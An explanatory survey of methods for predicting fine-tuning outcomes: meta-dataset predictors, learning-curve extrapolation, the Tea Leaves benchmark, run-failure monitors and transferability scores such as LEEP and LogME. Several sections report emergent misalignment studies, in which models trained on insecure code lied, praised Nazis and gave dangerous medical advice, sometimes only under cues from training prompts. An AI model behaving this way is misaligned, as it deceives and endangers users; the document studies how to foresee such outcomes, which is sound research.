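# Predicting the Outcome of a Fine-Tuning Run from Many Small Training Runs

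## What is being predicted, and from what

Fine-tuning takes an existing language model and trains it further on a chosen dataset, usually to make it better at one kind of work. Developers normally learn how well it worked only after training. Suppose a hospital group wants to adapt an open model using 10,000 clinical questions with good answers. Before paying for the training, it wants to know how well the new model will answer clinical questions and what else will change, such as whether the model will get worse at arithmetic or start agreeing with patients who are wrong. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) opens with much the same case and points out that a failed attempt can use hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and still leave the provider with a worse model than it started with.

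### The run and the predictor

A run is one complete fine-tuning, defined by the base model M, the dataset D, the recipe H and the random seed s. The recipe is the training method and its settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each step. The seed determines the random choices, such as the order of the examples. Training, written A, produces a new model M′ = A(M, D, H, s), and a test of M′ gives the outcome R.

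A predictor F has to do without M′. Its input is a list of numbers V describing the run, called features (the number of examples, the learning rate and so on), and its output is an estimate, P = F(V). Fitting it takes a meta-dataset, a table of past runs in which each row holds one run's features and its measured outcome. With N rows, the fit looks for the F that minimizes

(1/N) Σ Δ(F(Vₙ), Rₙ)

where Δ is a penalty for missing, most often the squared difference. This is the formulation of Luo and colleagues, slightly widened. They hold the base model fixed, describe a run by its dataset and hyperparameters, and average each outcome over three seeds.

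Averaging over seeds matters because nobody can predict the effect of a seed from its number. F can at best estimate the mean over seeds, so the scatter around that mean sets a minimum for its typical error. If otherwise identical runs have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, no predictor can have a typical error much below 2 on single runs. For averages of three runs, the minimum drops to 2/√3, or about 1.2. When the outcome is a behaviour, the choice of seed can change the conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained Llama-3.1-70B on code with security holes under two seeds and found a significant rise in misaligned answers with only one of them.

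The underlying problem, predicting which algorithm is likely to do best on a given task, is much older than language models. Rice (1975) named it in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. Machine-learning researchers began treating it as a learning task in the early 1990s, according to *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection* (2009), and their work grew into the field of meta-learning. Vanschoren (2018), in *Meta-Learning*, describes predictors that estimate an algorithm's accuracy on a new dataset from simple properties of that dataset, such as its size or how skewed its columns are. This work assumes that the same configuration performs similarly on similar problems, as *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025) states. Vanschoren warns that past experience does not help when the new task is unrelated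 to the old ones.

### What a recipe can contain

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

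LoRA can be used with any of these methods. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 32 trains two thin matrices with about 262,000 numbers in total, while full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million.

The training method affects how much there is to predict from. In SFT, the text that will shape the model exists before the run, so anyone can measure it. In reinforcement learning, most of that text doesn't exist yet, so the base model may matter more. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to give bad answers using both methods, offers a hint of this. Under reinforcement learning, models without prior safety training became more misaligned than models with it, but there was no such difference under SFT.

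### Four kinds of outcome

The easiest outcome to measure is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct text. It is the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If the loss on clinical answers kept out of training falls from 1.9 to 1.2, the model's uncertainty has fallen from the equivalent of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens to choosing among about three.

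A capability score is a model's result on a test whose questions have right answers. The usual example is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

A behaviour rate is the share of a model's sampled responses to a fixed set of prompts that show a given behaviour. If 14 of 240 answers to open questions recommend something harmful, the rate is about 6%. Even if the answers were independent, the sampling error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 3% or 9%. Both this sampling error and the noise from seeds affect a predictor.

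A disposition is a tendency, such as a readiness to deceive, that appears across many kinds of situation. No single test measures it, so researchers have to infer it from several behaviour rates, which don't always move together. Among the combinations of model and seed that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, 15 got worse on at least one of two tests, one of broad misalignment and one of truthfulness, but only 5 got worse on both. Somebody who measured only one of these rates and called it "the model's honesty" or "its alignment" would have been wrong about most of these models.

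### Two runs that differ only in their data

Emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw, made it urgent to predict the last two kinds of outcome. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, their dataset held 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for unsafe code, and the answers gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after SFT on this data, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts surveyed by Betley and colleagues before publication did not predict this result.

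The cleanest comparison comes from a later repetition, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), which trained one copy of GPT-4o on the original insecure dataset and another on its secure counterpart, using the same recipe. Each version answered eight open-ended questions 30 times, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The untouched model averaged 93.2, the one trained on secure code 95.7, and the one trained on insecure code 67.7. The insecure version showed no statistically detectable loss on a sample of MMLU questions, so its capability score alone would not have revealed the drop in alignment.

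Watching how well the model fits its training data wouldn't have helped either. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training, and in one run DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40. Up to then, its answers on other subjects were not significantly more misaligned than those of the same model trained on secure code. The misalignment appeared in the remaining steps.

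The original study also had a third dataset, in which the user explains that the insecure code is for teaching. The model still learned to write vulnerable code, but Betley's team found no emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and did find misalignment when they added cues from the training prompts to their test questions. The outcome therefore depends on both the model and the test prompts, and the choice of prompts can change the measured rate a great deal. The original headline misalignment rate for GPT-4o was 20%, on eight questions picked because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Both figures are valid, but a predictor fitted to the first would be badly off on the second.

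### When to predict, and what it costs

Prediction takes the least compute when it is done before any training, from descriptions alone: statistics of the dataset, the settings in the recipe, and facts about the base model. Luo and colleagues estimate that this takes a few minutes on one GPU for 10,000 examples. A language model can also read the data and judge what training on it will lead to, as in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which predicts misbehaviour. Descriptions don't capture how a particular model will react to particular data.

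A probe run, which is a short start of a training run made only to collect features such as how fast the loss falls, supplies some of that. The 100-step probes of Luo and colleagues took 7.76 minutes on average, while ten full runs take about 30 GPU-hours in their illustrative example. If a probe occupies one GPU, it uses about 4% of the compute of a full run. However, a probe length that suits one setting may not suit another. The DeepSeek run above lasted only about 40 steps, and a probe that stopped at the eighth would have ended while the model still looked fine.

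The third option is to complete some smaller runs, for instance by training a smaller model on the same data, and to predict the large run from their results. Training cost grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a model with 0.5 billion parameters costs about a fourteenth as much to train as one with 7 billion. The smaller runs give the team measured outcomes, including behaviour. Chen and colleagues test a forecaster that receives the results of weaker models on the same dataset. However, small models may not show the effect at all. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned under both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. A trial on an 8-billion-parameter model would not have revealed the problem. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. Whether a small trial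 is informative therefore depends on the data, which is what the team is trying to judge.

Building the meta-dataset also takes compute. At 3 GPU-hours each, 1,000 past runs take 3,000 GPU-hours. In the illustration by Luo and colleagues, screening out the failures reduces the compute for ten candidates from 30 GPU-hours to 18.7, a saving of about 1.1 per candidate. At that rate, the predictor would have to screen about 2,700 further candidates to save as much compute as the meta-dataset used. That makes it a reasonable choice for a company that fine-tunes models constantly and has kept records of its runs, but a poor one for a hospital with one dataset. This calculation leaves out any value in not creating a misaligned model in the first place.

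### How to score a predictor

Take four runs that scored 50, 55, 60 and 65 on some test, for which a predictor had given 52, 54, 63 and 64.

- **RMSE**, the root mean squared error, is the typical size of a miss in the units of the outcome. The misses are 2, 1, 3 and 1, their squares average 3.75, and the root of that is 1.9 points.
- **R-squared** compares the squared misses with those of a dull rival that always gives the average score. Here the sums are 15 and 125, so R² is 1 − 15/125 = 0.88.
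- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's is the common one) asks only whether the order is right. It is, so the value is 1.

These measures can disagree badly. Adding 10 points to every prediction leaves the rank correlation at 1 but raises the RMSE to 10.9. The shifted predictions would still be fine for choosing the best of the four datasets, but useless for deciding whether any of them is worth a run. R² also depends on how much the runs' scores differ from each other, so a predictor can score well on it largely because the meta-dataset contains very different runs. If the four runs had scored 56, 57, 58 and 59, the same prediction errors would have given an R² of −2.

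Other outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a behaviour became more common. Say a predictor gives four runs probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the behaviour becomes more common in the first and third.

- **AUROC** is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher forecast than a random negative one. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so it is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.
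- The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between forecast and result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here it is (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.225, and lower is better.
- **Calibration** means that the probabilities can be taken at face value. If a predictor gives 100 runs a 70% chance and the behaviour appears in 50 of them, it is overconfident.

AUROC is blind to calibration. Halve all four probabilities and it stays at 0.75, but the Brier score worsens to 0.28.

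Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is usually too easy to beat because a forecaster can do better just by knowing the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs across runs in general. In the test cases of Chen and colleagues, the answer was yes about 22% of the time. Always forecasting 0.22 there would score 0.17 without looking at the data, and always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time.

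## Extrapolating a run from its early steps

A learning curve records how some measure of a model, usually the loss, changes over the steps of training. Extrapolation means predicting the rest of the curve from its first part. In its simplest form it needs no meta-dataset, because it uses only the early steps of the run itself, which a probe run supplies. An obvious, simple baseline is to assume that the curve will stay at the last value observed.

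### Fitting a formula

The usual starting point is a power law,

L(t) = a + b·t^(−c)

where t is the number of steps, a is the floor that the loss approaches, b sets how far above the floor it starts, and c sets how quickly it closes the gap. Software searches for the a, b and c that make the squared differences from the observed losses as small as possible. The forecast is the value of the formula at the final step.

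Suppose a run will last 20,000 steps, and its loss is 3.256 after 2,500 steps, 3.057 after 5,000 and 2.921 after 10,000. The first doubling of steps lowered the loss by 0.199 and the second by 0.136, which is 68% as much. Under a power law that proportion is the same for every doubling (here it corresponds to c = 0.55), so the next doubling should lower the loss by 68% of 0.136, or 0.093, to 2.828 at step 20,000. Subtracting the drops from all later doublings gives a floor of 2.628.

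Small errors in the measured values cause larger errors in the forecast and the estimated floor. If noise had pushed the middle value up by 0.01, to 3.067, the forecast would fall by 0.02 and the estimated floor by 0.2. Real fits use many more than three points for this reason, but even then the floor is usually the least reliable part.

The example also assumes a constant learning rate, but most recipes lower the rate towards the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting a good solution. When the rate drops, the weights settle and the loss falls faster than the earlier trend. Suppose the recipe holds the rate at 0.0002 until step 16,000 and then lowers it linearly to zero at step 20,000. The first 10,000 steps are the same as before, so the fit still gives a final loss of 2.828, but the run would finish at about 2.778. The power law misses about a third of the improvement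 in the second half of the run. At a constant rate, the model would need about 34,000 steps to reach the same loss.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted the formula behind these figures to the training of a 594-million-parameter model:

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps up to s, a rough measure of how far the weights have travelled. S₂ measures how much the rate has come down, and when:

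S₂ = Σᵢ Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·λ^(i−k), for i from 1 to s and k from 1 to i

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, and λ, which they set to 0.999, makes the effect of each reduction in the rate fade slowly. They added this fading because the loss kept responding for some time after the rate changed. At the end of the example run, S₁ is 3.6 and S₂ is about 0.151, which gives 2.778.

Developers choose the schedule in advance, so a predictor can use it. Tissue and colleagues fitted a formula to two curves of 20,000 steps, then predicted whole curves of 60,000 steps under schedules they had not used in the fit, with a mean error of about 0.2%. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) also predicts full curves from fewer than three observed ones. But the constants in Tissue and colleagues' formula hold only for one model size, one dataset and one set of other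 hyperparameters, and they come from pretraining, which means training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning often goes through the same data several times, and the loss can drop suddenly at the start of each new pass, or epoch. The first fifth of a three-epoch run ends before any such drop, so a curve fitted to it can't be used to predict them.

### From one curve to a distribution

Unlike a single fitted line, a Bayesian extrapolation shows how far off it could be. It starts with a prior, which describes the curves that are plausible before anyone has seen the run, and then gives more weight to the curves that pass close to the observed points. The forecast is the spread of the weighted curves at the final step, and it is wide when the early points are compatible with many endings.

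Tobias Domhan and colleagues extrapolated learning curves in 2015 using mixtures of 11 curve formulas. There is no simple way to calculate the forecast, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which collects a large sample of plausible parameter values. MCMC has to be rerun for every curve. In a later comparison in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the most accurate MCMC setting took over 100 seconds per forecast.

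Their replacement, LC-PFN, does the heavy computation once, beforehand. They wrote a generator of artificial learning curves that mixes three formulas, one of them a power law, with random weights and parameters, and adds a little noise. It rejects any curve that leaves the range from 0 to 1 or ends below where it started. For a loss, which should go down, they rescale the curve and flip it. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 10 million of these curves. In each training batch they cut the curves at a random point and trained the network to predict the part after the cut from the part before it. For each future step, the network outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. The training penalizes it for putting low probability on the value that occurs, which pushes its output towards the exact Bayesian answer for the prior defined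 by the generator.

Training LC-PFN took about eight hours on one GPU. It can then take the start of a real curve and return a distribution over the rest in under a tenth of a second, without refitting. On artificial curves, it assigned slightly more probability to the true continuation than the best MCMC setting did.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used LC-PFN to decide when to abandon a run. They stopped a run if its predicted chance of beating the best model so far was below 5%. On 45 of 53 tasks, this was two to six times faster than training every candidate to the end. It failed on three image-recognition tasks, where the curves had a bend in the middle. LC-PFN couldn't forecast that shape because no curve in its prior had it.

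A lab tuning a recipe normally has several unfinished runs at once, and each run can help predict the others. Gargiani, Klein and colleagues (2019) trained networks on real curves together with their hyperparameters in *Probabilistic Rollouts for Learning Curve Extrapolation Across Hyperparameter Settings*. Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues (2024) did something similar with artificial data to train FT-PFN, described in *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization*. To generate a set of related curves, they used a neural network with random weights to turn hyperparameters into curve parameters, so that similar settings tend to produce similar curves. They also allowed curves to stall or get worse partway through. The trained FT-PFN takes several partial curves with their settings as input and forecasts any of them, which helps in deciding which paused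 run to resume. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) still uses networks of this family to extrapolate.

### Stopping everything after one epoch

Much of this work aims to drop bad candidates early, and a very crude rule does this surprisingly well. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024) simulated searches over 200 random configurations on 17 datasets, with 100 epochs as a full run. Their rule is to train every candidate for one epoch, then train only the best three to the end. This takes about 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training every candidate fully.

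They compared rules of this kind, using from 1 to 100 epochs, with LC-PFN, a parametric extrapolator, and successive halving, which repeatedly drops the weaker candidates. They tested each method at several settings, from cautious to aggressive. On nearly every dataset, using a fixed number of epochs gave the best range of trade-offs between the amount of training and final accuracy, although using just one epoch sometimes lost a little accuracy. LC-PFN came last on every dataset, mostly because its predictions were too optimistic and so nearly every candidate was allowed to continue.

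The rule works because some of the eventual best models were already among the best after one epoch. The search also included many very poor configurations, which a simple forecast can rule out. On a few datasets, about 80% of the models ended up worse than a constant guess.

This changes how to interpret the speed-ups reported for LC-PFN. Adriaensen and colleagues compared it with never stopping and with stopping after a period without improvement, and both are weaker baselines than stopping every run after one epoch. An elaborate extrapolator helps choose between runs only if their curves cross later and it can predict which ones will. It is more useful when someone needs the predicted value itself, as the hospital in the previous section does.

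The result also comes from small fully connected networks. Language models are often fine-tuned for only one to three epochs, so stopping after one epoch may save no compute. Egele and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the losses within the first epoch instead.

### The Tea Leaves benchmark

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested how well these methods work on language models. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real runs: 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 community runs that 184 people and groups had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run and predicts the curve at eight later points. Forecasters that are language models also receive the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the training code.

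The score compares each forecast with the dull rival:

skill = 1 − (mean error of the forecast) / (mean error of repeating the last value)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for repeating the last value, and negative for anything worse. In one small pretraining run, the loss was 6.79 at the cutoff and 5.14 at the end. Repeating 6.79 gives a mean error of 1.24 over the eight points. Claude Opus 5's forecast had a mean error of 0.045, for a skill of 0.96. When the model was given only the curve, its error was 0.58 and its skill 0.53. Zhao and colleagues combine runs by taking the geometric mean of the error ratios, so halving the error on one run and doubling it on another cancel out.

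| Skill | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning loss | Reinforcement-learning reward | Community runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

On pretraining and fine-tuning losses together, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62, a gap that could be chance. A plain power-law fit scored 0.44. LC-PFN comes strikingly close for a model that was trained only on artificial curves and has no information about the experiment. The shape of a smooth loss curve seems to hold most of the information useful for predicting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over LC-PFN is clearer on the fine-tuning runs alone, where it is 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16).

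Rewards are much noisier than losses. In the first fifth of a run, the noise can be as large as the trend, and repeating the last value is hard to beat. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 there, against 0.13 for LC-PFN. Information about the experiment raised its score from 0.33, but the same information lowered its score on fine-tuning losses by 0.19. Some other strong models did badly on rewards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, worse than repeating the last value, because it kept predicting improvements that didn't happen.

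Every method lost most of its skill on the community runs. Sparse logging explains much more of this drop than poor documentation does. In a stretch covering 2% of a run, the curated logs typically had 59 measurements and the community logs had 7. When Zhao and colleagues thinned out the curated logs to match and added similar noise, they reproduced 95% of the difference in how well even the best smooth curve, chosen with hindsight, could fit. Poor documentation doesn't seem to be the reason, since deleting the identifying details or adding everything available from the models' web pages changed the language models' errors by at most 4%. Logging runs densely should make them easier to predict, and it adds almost no overhead when the measurement is a loss.

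Seed noise also limits how accurate a prediction can be. In a set of small runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves, final loss varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.006. The learning-rate error in the worked example above was about eight times as large, so there is often room to predict loss more accurately before reaching the limit set by seed noise.

Zhao and colleagues' results on choosing between runs are similar to those of Egele and colleagues. They replayed past sweeps, which are groups of runs that vary a few settings, and continued only the runs with the best forecasts at the 20% mark. On two collections of pretraining sweeps, continuing only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast to be best in each sweep gave a final loss within 1% of the sweep's range from the best. This took 33.5% less training on one collection and 42.6% less on the other than continuing enough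 of the runs that were ahead at that point to do as well. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, choosing runs by the model's forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were ahead.

### Failing runs

Spotting runs that are going to fail would save a lot of compute, but none of the forecasters does this reliably. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that had visibly failed, for instance through a collapse in the reward or a jump in the loss that never came back down, and matched each with two healthy runs. When the forecasters saw a window of the log ending 2% of the planned run before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked failing runs above healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.73. When the window ended 10% before the failure, this fell to 0.61 and 0.67, respectively. LC-PFN stayed around chance throughout, which isn't surprising because the curves it was trained on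 all end higher than they start.

In a more realistic test, the monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm per run, with a limit of one false alarm per five healthy runs. A threshold on how far the model had drifted from its starting point caught 51% of the failures, but Zhao and colleagues had used the same measure to label 38 of the failures. The best of the other monitors, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curve, caught 41%. If one run in ten fails, a monitor like the decision trees would catch about 4 of the 10 failures in 100 runs but also stop 18 healthy runs, so few teams would let it stop their training jobs automatically.

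### What other runs add

The forecasts so far have used only the early steps of the run being predicted. Zhao and colleagues also built a database of 1,726 past runs and, for each test question, looked up the three with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the question's own sweep. Adding the complete curves of those three runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. Three random runs cut it by only about 3%, and a database of 17 runs gave no clear benefit, so the gain depends on having similar runs in the database. The effect also varies by question, and the error more than doubled on 11 to 16% of them.

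FT-PFN, which is not a language model, did about as well with the same three neighbours, scoring 0.82 against 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without neighbours, it had scored only 0.29 on the main test. By comparison, giving the language models a sandbox, Python and literature search changed their skill by at most 0.11, sometimes for the worse, and made them cost 2 to 18 times as much.

A language model can also be trained on past runs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters, on 918 logged runs, using LoRA and about 1.2 GPU-hours. From the early curve and the settings, it predicts each future value as a ratio to the last one observed. On the benchmark it scored 0.69 for pretraining and 0.61 for fine-tuning, about level with Claude Opus 5. However, they had picked the training recipe after seeing test scores, and about half of the 918 runs had some link,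 often a loose one, to a run in the tests. A later check on 129 newer runs from new owners is therefore more convincing. The small model scored 0.72 on it, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.74, and an ordinary ensemble of decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76. NCPL and NeuNeu, two more specialized predictors trained on past runs, had done worse than LC-PFN on the main test.

Results for rewards were again different. The small model scored −0.33, and a larger version got worse as its training pool grew, mostly from added pretraining runs. A later model, trained on a better mix that included 1,349 reinforcement-learning runs, reached a skill of 0.22 on rewards in a separate set of runs.

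Some of the material for such a database is already public. Zhao and colleagues listed 47,929 models on Hugging Face and found 14,370 accessible repositories with a file recording the state of training, of which they fetched and parsed 4,503. They found another 19,650 run identities on public pages of experiment-tracking software, though some had no usable data. Their method could handle 6,780 of the 17,805 records they collected. After they removed poor curves, duplicates and relatives of the test runs, their strictest training pool held 1,463 runs.

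### When the outcome is a behaviour

These public logs mainly contain training metrics such as loss and reward. Even a perfect forecast of the loss could be useless to somebody worried about a model's behaviour. The loss on insecure code measures how well the model predicts insecure code, not how it would answer questions about medicine or history. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run described earlier, the misalignment appeared after the model had gained most of its coding skill.

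*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked two other quantities that are easy to log during training: gradient norms, which measure how steeply the loss changes with the weights at each step, and the similarity of the LoRA matrices at different points in training. Both sometimes changed abruptly, but these changes did not reliably coincide with shifts in behaviour.

To extrapolate a behaviour, a team has to measure its rate several times during the run, which takes far more work than recording a loss. Ten measurements of 240 answers each require 2,400 answers, and each measurement still has the sampling error described earlier. The resulting curve would be sparse and noisy, much like the rewards and community logs on which the forecasters in Tea Leaves did worst.

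Timing may be the harder problem. A Tea Leaves forecast would begin 20% of the way through the DeepSeek run, at step 8, before the misalignment appeared. A behaviour curve would have looked flat at that point, so extending it would have missed the later rise. Predicting that rise would have required evidence from outside the curve, such as earlier runs on similar data in which the same rise had occurred.

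## Scoring a model and a dataset without training

Transferability estimation tries to predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning without training it. The usual method is to run the target data through the base model once (a forward pass) and calculate a score from the output. A team with twenty candidate models can score all of them and fine-tune only the one with the highest score. The score is meant only to rank the candidates, so a score of −0.4 does not correspond to any particular accuracy.

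### LEEP

The early work was mostly about image classifiers. Suppose θ is a classifier trained on some source task with labels z, and the target dataset has n examples xᵢ with a different set of labels yᵢ. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a score with three steps:

1. Run each target example through the classifier, which gives a probability θ(xᵢ)_z for every source label z.
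2. Work out how the two sets of labels line up. P̂(y, z) is the sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over the examples with target label y, divided by n. Dividing that by the total for z gives P̂(y|z).
3. Predict each target label by way of the source labels, and average the log-probabilities of the correct ones:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P̂(yᵢ|z)·θ(xᵢ)_z )

Say a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and a hospital wants to sort patients' comments into satisfied and dissatisfied. The hospital has four labelled comments.

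| Comment | Correct label | θ: positive | θ: negative | Predicted probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | satisfied | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | satisfied | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | dissatisfied | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | dissatisfied | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The positive column sums to 1.6 for the two satisfied comments, so P̂(satisfied, positive) = 1.6/4 = 0.4. The whole column sums to 2.0, so P̂(positive) = 2.0/4 = 0.5 and P̂(satisfied|positive) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The same steps give P̂(satisfied|negative) = 0.2. The prediction for comment 1 is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The score is the mean log of the last column, which is −0.39. A classifier that gave both labels probability 0.5 on every comment would score log 0.5 = −0.69, so the film-review model is the better starting point.

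In one test, Nguyen and colleagues drew 200 target tasks, each with 2 to 100 classes, from a collection of images and compared each task's LEEP score with its accuracy after transfer. More classes tend to lower LEEP and usually lower accuracy too, so some of the agreement between the two may just reflect the number of classes.

LEEP also estimates P̂(y|z) and tests it on the same examples, so it behaves like a training error, as Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *PACTran*. It also requires source labels, which a language model doesn't have.

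### LogME and PACTran

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) needs no source labels. It uses the model's representation of each example, which is the D numbers the network computes just before its output. These form a table F with one row per example. A linear model then predicts the labels as y = Fw plus noise, where w is a list of D weights.

The obvious score is how well the best w fits. But when D is large and examples are few, some w will fit almost any labels, including random ones. LogME averages the fit over all possible weights instead:

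p(y|F) = ∫ p(w)·p(y|F, w) dw

This quantity is the evidence. It is high only if a good share of the plausible weights predict the labels well, so one lucky w doesn't help much. You and colleagues assume that the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/α and the noise one with variance 1/β. The integral then has an exact solution:

log p(y|F) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2) mᵀm − ½ log|A|

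Here A = αI + βFᵀF, and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy is the most probable set of weights. The software alternates between computing m and adjusting α and β to raise the evidence, usually for no more than three rounds, and then divides the log evidence by n. For classification, it treats each class as a column of zeros and ones and averages the scores over the columns. Scoring the candidates this way can be up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning each one.

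Treating classes as numbers and using squared error is a bit of a fudge, since classifiers normally train on log loss. PACTran uses log loss. It relies on a theorem that limits, with high probability, the error on new data:

error on new data ≤ error on the sample + (1/λ)·KL(Q‖P) + constant

P is a distribution over output layers chosen before seeing the data, Q is one chosen afterwards, KL measures how far Q has moved from P, and λ sets the weight of the KL term. The PACTran score is the lowest value the right-hand side can reach, excluding the constant.

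All three scores treat the representation as frozen, which is accurate if training only fits a new output layer. Full fine-tuning changes the representation, and so does LoRA, because its added matrices change the layers' outputs. The scores therefore describe a representation that the run will partly replace.

In *Evidence > Intuition*, Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2022) calculated LogME for seven language encoders (models that turn text into representations) on ten tasks. With frozen encoders and averaged representations, LogME's correlation with final performance was above 0.8 on eight of the ten tasks. The correlation generally fell after full fine-tuning but mostly stayed positive. Over all 32 setups, 30 correlations were positive, and in 20 of them the higher-scoring of two encoders was the better choice at least about 71% of the time. When twelve practitioners ranked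 the same encoders by judgement, their rankings correlated negatively with performance three times as often as LogME did. LEEP did poorly in preliminary tests.

A baseline that takes even less compute casts doubt on many of the earlier results. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) re-examined a standard benchmark of 11 image models. They scored rankings with a weighted form of Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of models is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. LogME averaged 0.57, while a fixed ranking, based mostly on model size and identical for every dataset, got 0.91. When they removed the larger relatives of some models, nearly all the scores fell below 0.6 on most datasets. Much of the metrics' apparent accuracy therefore came from favoring larger models, which can be identified without a forward pass.

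Researchers still use these scores for medical images, with mixed results. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME reached a τ of about 0.83 on surgical video, while another score, TransRate, tended to rank the models in reverse order.

### What replaced them for language models

The older scores focus on classification and regression, but a language model's answer to a clinical question has no class label to predict. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) gives this focus as one reason why people choosing language models did not adopt those scores. Its own method requires training. It fits a curve of loss against the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolates, with an extra term for the data that the model has in effect already learned. *LENSLLM* (2025) reports better fits with a later variant.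 ProxyLM, one of the baselines for Luo and colleagues, estimates a large model's result from those of smaller models.

In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) score base models without training them. A base model is often bad at following instructions, so its own answers are a poor guide to its potential. The score is instead the share of answer pairs in which the base model assigns a higher probability to the good answer than to the flawed one. To make each pair, one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion on a checklist, then a version of similar length that fails a few of them, and another model checks both. On a benchmark of complex instructions, the score correlated at 0.91 with the performance of the base models' instruction-tuned versions. By contrast, accuracy on multiple-choice exams such as MMLU was only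 weakly related to later performance on health questions.

Model size could account for a good part of the 0.91, as it did for the image models, because these models ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Their instruction-tuned versions also came from different companies with different recipes, which makes the 0.91 harder to interpret. The score is more convincing where it ranked a 4-billion-parameter model above an older 7-billion-parameter one, because the smaller model did turn out better after reinforcement learning.

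### Perplexity and other pre-training indicators

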